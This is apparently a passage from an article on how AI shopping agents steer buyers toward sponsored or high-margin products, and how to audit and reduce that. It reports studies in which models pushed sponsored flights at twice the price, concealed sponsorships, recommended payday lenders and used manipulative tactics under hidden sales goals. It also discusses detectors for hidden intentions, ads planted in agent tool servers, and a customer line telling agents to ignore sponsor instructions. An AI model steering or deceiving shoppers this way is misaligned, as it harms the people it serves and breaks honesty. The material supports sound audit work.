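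The European proposal would let an agent with a conflict of interest proceed once the shopper has confirmed. Legal 500 notes that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy by itself, while one that earns commission would have to stop and ask each time. This would give operators a reason to avoid conflicts, but shoppers may soon confirm without reading, as they do with cookie banners. In the bookshop experiment, a warning and labels did little to reduce sales of sponsored books, so a confirmation button may not protect people much either.

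It's also unclear what loyalty to a shopper requires when their preferences aren't settled. If the agent's question determines how much sound quality matters to them, recommending either pair could count as loyal afterwards. Courts applying a duty about outcomes would have to decide which preference was real. They could avoid most of this problem if the duty were about the agent's reasons, because they could ask whether it chose the question to help the shopper or to earn more.

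Retailers raise a different objection. Shoppers don't expect a shoe shop's assistant to recommend the shop across the road, and a company's directors have duties to its shareholders. In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen made a related argument against treating social media companies as fiduciaries, because their managers would owe loyalty both to users and to shareholders whose profits depend on exploiting users' data. The AI AGENT Act assumes that people get their agents from third parties and leaves the FTC to write special rules for agents affiliated with a platform. Amazon's own assistant might therefore face different duties from an independent agent that shops at Amazon.

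These objections are stronger against a general duty to find the best deal than against a narrower rule that an operator's earnings must not influence its agent's questions, ranking or caveats. Under the narrower rule, the operator could still sell clearly separate advertisements and earn the same commission on every product. A retailer's agent could limit its recommendations to the retailer's own headphones, but it could not let A's higher margin lead it to ask about sound.

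The narrower rule makes most sense for general chatbots and for agents that buy without asking. It is harder to justify for a shop's own assistant, because people expect its advice to be less impartial. A retailer could still avoid the need for steering by stocking and pricing its headphones so that the most profitable pair was the best match for most people.

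## How to test an agent for steering and reduce it

A retailer may say that its agent recommends the most profitable headphones only because they are the best match for most customers. An auditor can test this claim by holding many conversations that differ in only one respect, such as which pair earns the retailer more, and comparing the agent's recommendations.

### Running an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether sponsorship affects an agent that sells headphones A and B. The audit could go like this:

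1. Write several shopper profiles with fixed attribute weights. One shopper might weight sound, battery and price equally, while another gives sound 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. A second language model plays each shopper and answers the agent's questions from the profile.
2. Choose one thing to vary. To test sponsorship, tell the agent that A is sponsored in a third of the conversations, that B is in another third, and that neither is in the rest. To test order, shuffle the catalogue. To test questions, give the agent different fixed sets of them. To test tone, change the wording and keep the facts.
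3. Repeat each version many times in fresh conversations, because a model can answer the same request differently.
4. Record the agent's questions, its shortlist, its caveats about each product and the shopper's choice.
5. Compare the versions separately for each profile. An agent that pushes A on some shoppers and B on others could look neutral on average.

Sponsoring each product in turn separates the effect of sponsorship from an agent's bias towards a brand. If the agent recommends A 60% of the time when A is sponsored and recommends A 58% of the time when B is sponsored, it favours A, but sponsorship has little effect.

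This audit can show whether the agent asks about sound more often when A has the higher margin. It can't measure the inclusion effect, because a simulated shopper keeps the same weights whatever the agent asks. To learn whether the question changes what people want, the auditor needs human participants, who could answer different sets of questions and then choose between pairs of headphones without the agent, as the tent shoppers did.

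Operators can run all of these tests, and so can regulators who have access to the agent's instructions. Outsiders can't switch a sponsor on and off, so they have to create accounts and watch what the agent does. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a plan for 1,120 accounts, 80 for each of 14 invented people. Verification checks meant to keep out fake customers also blocked many of these accounts, and the researchers ended up with 826.

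### Three measures of steering

The simplest measure is the change in the target product's selection rate. In the logit example used earlier, a shopper with equal weights picks A 21% of the time without promotion and 62% of the time with strong persuasion, a rise of 41 percentage points. With 100 conversations in each version, the margin of error is about 12 points, which is small enough to detect such a large effect. But the auditor would need about 1,100 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 26%.

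A higher selection rate doesn't show that shoppers lost anything. An audit should therefore also measure the loss of value, which is the value of the best available product minus the value of the one the shopper chose. Suppose the same persuasion, worth 1.8 points in the logit model, reaches both kinds of shopper:

| Shopper | Selection rate of A | Average loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Rises from 21% to 62% | Rises from 0.28 to 0.82 points |
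| Sound-heavy weights | Rises from 60% to 90% | Falls from 0.16 to 0.04 points |

Promoting A makes both shoppers more likely to choose it, but harms only the shopper who would be better off with B. "Best available" has to include products the agent left off its shortlist. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by hiding B.

The third measure is the gap between influence and detection, and it requires human participants. In the bookshop experiment, persuasion raised the selection rate of sponsored books by 38.8 points compared with search, while the share of people who reported bias rose by only 10.6 points, a gap of 28.2 points. Concealed persuasion had a smaller gap of 15.4 points, with influence at 18.3 and detection at 2.9, even though detection was lower relative to influence. An auditor should therefore report influence and detection as well as the gap. Labels cut the gap to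 about 5 points but left most of the influence in place, so a small gap doesn't mean that shoppers are protected.

### Putting a price on influence

Selection rates can't go above 100%, so they don't show which of two strong influences is stronger. *A Cue's Hidden Price* avoids this by measuring influence in money. The researchers showed models two matched products and added a sentence to one, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price in steps of a few per cent. The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which the model chooses the promoted product no more than half the time.

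At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the 10,000-customer claim in all 144 trials. When that product cost 12.9% more, or about $17 on a $130 product, the model chose it half the time, so the claim had roughly the same effect as a discount of that size.

Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The two measures can rank influences differently. A low-stock warning won 95% of trials at equal prices but had a price-equivalent of only 1.6%. Describing one product as kept by nine in ten buyers and its rival as returned by one in ten won only 72% of trials but had a price-equivalent of 22.3%.

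The researchers put each sentence on each product, and each product in each position, equally often. They also checked how models responded to price alone. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose it 1% of the time and Amazon's Nova Micro 44% of the time. A model that barely reacts to price will have a large price-equivalent even for a weak claim. In the logit model, if a claim adds b points and each 1% on the price takes away s points:

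price-equivalent = b / s

A claim worth 1 point has a price-equivalent of 20% if s is 0.05, but 10% if s is 0.1. Auditors should therefore be careful when comparing models on this measure alone. Rewording the task also changed the figures for strong claims by up to about 8 percentage points, and each product category had only six pairs. The measure is better for ranking influences than for giving exact prices.

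The experiment tested how sellers can influence an AI buyer. An auditor could test an operator's influence in the same way, by making product A sponsored and raising its price until the agent recommended it only half the time.

### A mild instruction and a flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions encouraged, but did not require, each model to prioritise airlines that paid the site commission. The customer could take a cheap unsponsored flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a preference for particular airlines couldn't explain the results.

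Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok-4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The price-equivalent of this mild instruction was therefore probably close to 100% or higher for most models, compared with 13% for the best-seller claim, though the products and most of the models were different.

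On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. A customer who mentions a good job can therefore get worse advice.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. When customers asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored alternative more favourably. But when it mentioned that alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. It was the only model tested that almost never recommended a payday lender to someone in financial trouble. The others recommended one at least 60% of the time, although their instructions were to promote the lenders only when the user would benefit.

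Wu and colleagues treat a model's refusal to push the sponsored flight as a sign of its own priorities, because the instruction let it choose. An operator could write a firmer instruction, so a good result for a model doesn't show that every agent built on it will avoid steering.

### How evaluation errors changed the results

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53.0%. The main finding therefore held up, although rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%.

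Errors in the researchers' software distorted their first results. They used a language model as a judge to record what the assistant recommended in each reply. One judge used up its word limit on reasoning and returned no verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% they expected.

In another case, the judge could read the assistant's private reasoning as well as its reply. The reasoning repeated the word "sponsoring" from the instructions, and the judge counted this as telling the customer about the sponsorship. The measured concealment rate was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. The software also stored some replies as blank because certain models put their answers in a different field.

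Even without such errors, the results depended on the choice of judge. Three judges scored the same 1,000 replies and put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. They agreed well on whether an assistant had mentioned the sponsored flight, but much less on whether it had concealed the sponsorship. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the 98% figure for Claude. Auditors should therefore publish their code and the full replies, and have people check a sample of the verdicts. Where possible, they should rely on facts that need little interpretation, such as which product the agent put in the basket.

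Maier and colleagues also varied the site's commission and the customer's wealth in tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. An auditor who varied only the commission might conclude that the operator's interests had no effect on the agent's recommendations, even though the instruction to favour sponsors was already causing most of the steering.

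The newest models in the flight tests date from spring 2026. Jiang and colleagues' test of hidden sales goals covered later models, and the results again depended heavily on the developer. A newer model isn't necessarily safer, so an operator that changes models needs to repeat the audit.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Counting manipulative tactics in an agent's replies is cheaper than testing people, but the count may be a poor measure of the agent's influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Google DeepMind that separately measures how often a model uses such tactics and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

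Nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards that favoured one side. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, and another had the same goal but instructions not to deceive people.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, compared with 8.8% of replies from the other version. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their views, agreed to sign a petition or offered a donation.

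The tactics seemed to matter more elsewhere. The version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their preferences between supplements. In the policy conversations, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

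The supplement task came closest to shopping, because people could give up part of a bonus to get a trial of the product. The share who did so didn't differ significantly among the two versions of the model and the cards. But the cards were one-sided too, so this shows only that the model had no clear advantage over biased reading material. The model may still have influenced people's choices.

Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A retailer that sells in several countries shouldn't rely on an audit in only one of them.

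None of the eight tactics covers choosing questions in a biased way or giving caveats only for unsponsored products. An agent could do both and still get a perfect score. An audit should therefore start by measuring what people choose, then use counts of tactics to help explain the result.

### What detectors miss

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether language models can detect hidden intentions, meaning covert goals such as promoting a product while seeming neutral. They instructed two small models to produce replies with ten kinds of hidden intention, along with ordinary replies for comparison. The detectors sometimes knew which kind to look for and sometimes had only a general description of manipulation:

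| Detector | Missed, knowing the kind | False alarms, knowing the kind | Missed, not knowing | False alarms, not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |

These error rates are worse than they look when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 10,000 conversations are manipulative. Without knowing what to look for, GPT-5.4 would catch 73 of them and raise 990 false alarms among the rest. The share of flagged conversations that are manipulative would be:

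73 / (73 + 990) ≈ 7%

The detector would be more useful for an agent that manipulated people in half of its conversations, because about 88% of its flags would then be correct. Real steering may be harder to detect than these examples, which were deliberately obvious and only one reply long.

An auditor can partly avoid this problem by comparing groups of conversations instead of trying to identify each manipulative one. Suppose GPT-5.4 flags 73% of manipulative conversations, and it flags 10% of all conversations when nothing is sponsored and 29% when A is. If its error rates are the same in both groups and no unsponsored conversation is manipulative, the share of manipulative conversations in the sponsored group is (29 − 10) / (73 − 10), or about 30%. The auditor still wouldn't know which shoppers were affected, but would have good reason to think the sponsorship caused the manipulation.

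### What shoppers can ask for

Shoppers can reduce sponsored recommendations a great deal by adding one sentence to their request. Maier and colleagues tested four such additions:

| What the customer adds | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
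| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Put every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking for a table worked best, and the three judges gave similar results for it. In these trials, the expensive flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the cheap one $500 to $700. At the midpoints of these ranges, customers who followed the open-weight models' advice would have overpaid by about $350 on average, compared with less than $10 with the table.

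However, the request also included a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule worked nearly as well without a table, so it may explain most of the improvement. It's less useful for headphones, where the cheapest pair often isn't the best. A headphone shopper could state a different rule, such as the best sound under £100, but this works only if they already know what they want.

The table can help only with products the agent includes. In the flight tests, the model had two flights and the customer asked for both. A shopping agent chooses from thousands of products and could fill a neutral-looking table with sponsored ones. Shoppers should also ask how the agent chose the products, or compare the table with a list from another source.

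The table is still the best-tested remedy here, and it is free. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for one, but acknowledge that this won't protect someone in financial distress who gets a recommendation for a payday loan, because that person is unlikely to be comparing options. Developers therefore have to prevent such recommendations themselves. The two OpenAI models recommended a payday lender in all 200 trials.

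### What operators can change

#### Questions

An operator could have its agent raise the same main attributes with every shopper, including attributes on which its most profitable product does badly. The tent experiments support this indirectly, since leaving attributes out mattered more than changing the order of the questions. To avoid tiring shoppers, the agent could ask about sound, comfort, battery life and price in one question.

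#### Order

Randomising the order of a shortlist stops an operator from selling the top place, but it also throws away useful information. In the earlier logit example, a shopper with equal weights gains most from seeing B first:

| Order of the shortlist | Chance of choosing A | Average loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 42% | 0.56 points |
| Random | 25% | 0.34 points |
| B always first | 9% | 0.12 points |

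An honest ranking is best for this shopper, so operators should randomise only between products that fit about equally well. Shuffling the catalogue before the model reads it has fewer drawbacks, because a product that ranks higher only because of catalogue order is no better for the shopper. An agent could rank several shuffled copies and average the results, though this would take some extra computing.

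#### Descriptions

Equal-length descriptions would help, but probably not much. The bookshop agents that hid their aim while keeping descriptions similar in length still nearly doubled sales of sponsored books compared with search. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, the best-seller claim was worth 10.6% when the rival product had a neutral sentence of the same length, and 12.9% when it had none. Most of the effect therefore came from what the sentence said. A better rule would be to cover the same attributes for every product and include each product's main drawback.

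#### Advertising

Separating advertising from answers removes the agent's reason to praise a sponsored product or play down its rivals. It works only if advertising also stays out of the material the agent reads. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined servers that supply agents with tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Only 0.57% of the 101,363 open servers showed evidence of advertising. But of the 6,499 advertisements collected, only 9.3% had an explicit "sponsored" label, and about 65% of the links hid their destination.

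An agent could therefore pass on an advertisement without its operator knowing. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that servers attach a tag to each advertisement and that the shopper's app display the tag regardless of what the model writes. This would prevent the model from dropping the disclosure, though a label may not change what shoppers choose.

#### Agents that answer only to the buyer

Telling an agent to serve only the customer doesn't reliably cancel an instruction to favour sponsors. In Maier's tests, it lowered GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. In Wu's tests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended sponsored flights more often after an instruction about whose interests to serve, even when the instruction was to consider only the customer. The researchers don't explain this increase, but it suggests that operators should remove the sponsors from the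 agent's instructions instead of adding a rule to ignore them.

An agent may also treat advertisements from others differently depending on whom it works for. Pouryousef and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wadi and Ma in which models were less likely to avoid sponsored products when their instructions said they worked for a booking platform. This is some evidence in favor of using agents with no stake in the sale, whether or not the law requires them.

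Sellers can still influence such an agent through their product listings. Models that no sponsor controlled treated a best-seller claim as worth 13% of the price. A buyer's agent should therefore also ignore, or at least check, the praise in listings.

### Companies' rules and independent checks

OpenAI (2026) says that ChatGPT's answers remain "independent and unbiased" as it expands advertising. Emma Lurie and colleagues published an independent audit of ChatGPT's ads in August 2026. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 ads, which were clearly separate from the text of the answers. Accounts simulating people on lower incomes were more likely to receive ads, though the researchers couldn't tell why.

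The audit supports OpenAI's account of where ads appear, but it doesn't test whether the answers themselves favor advertisers. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* says users can't check this without access to the company's training data or fine-tuning. That is true of a single user, but researchers could learn a good deal by tracking how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising.

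Suppose one brand's share of recommendations rises from 20% to 29% after it starts advertising, while similar brands that don't advertise rise from 20% to 26%. The extra 3 percentage points would be a reason to investigate but not proof of steering, because companies often advertise when they have a new product, and that product might deserve the recommendations.

Ordinary quality tests probably wouldn't reveal this kind of bias. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a chatbot to serve ads lowered its performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

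Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*), but it does run ads in the AI Mode of its search engine. Alexa for Shopping also carries ads, and an audit of it should test whether those ads change the agent's questions and its caveats about other products.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that its chatbot Claude would remain free of advertising and that advertisers wouldn't influence its answers. This covers Anthropic's own service. A developer's advertising policy is little help in predicting how a shop's agent will behave, because the retailer can give the same model different instructions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was one of the models that promoted sponsored books in the bookshop.

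The flight tests are similarly limited because they used instructions written by researchers, while ChatGPT and Alexa for Shopping run on private instructions and separate advertising systems. The companies could let outside auditors run identical conversations with advertising switched on and off, and publish the difference in what the agent asks and recommends.
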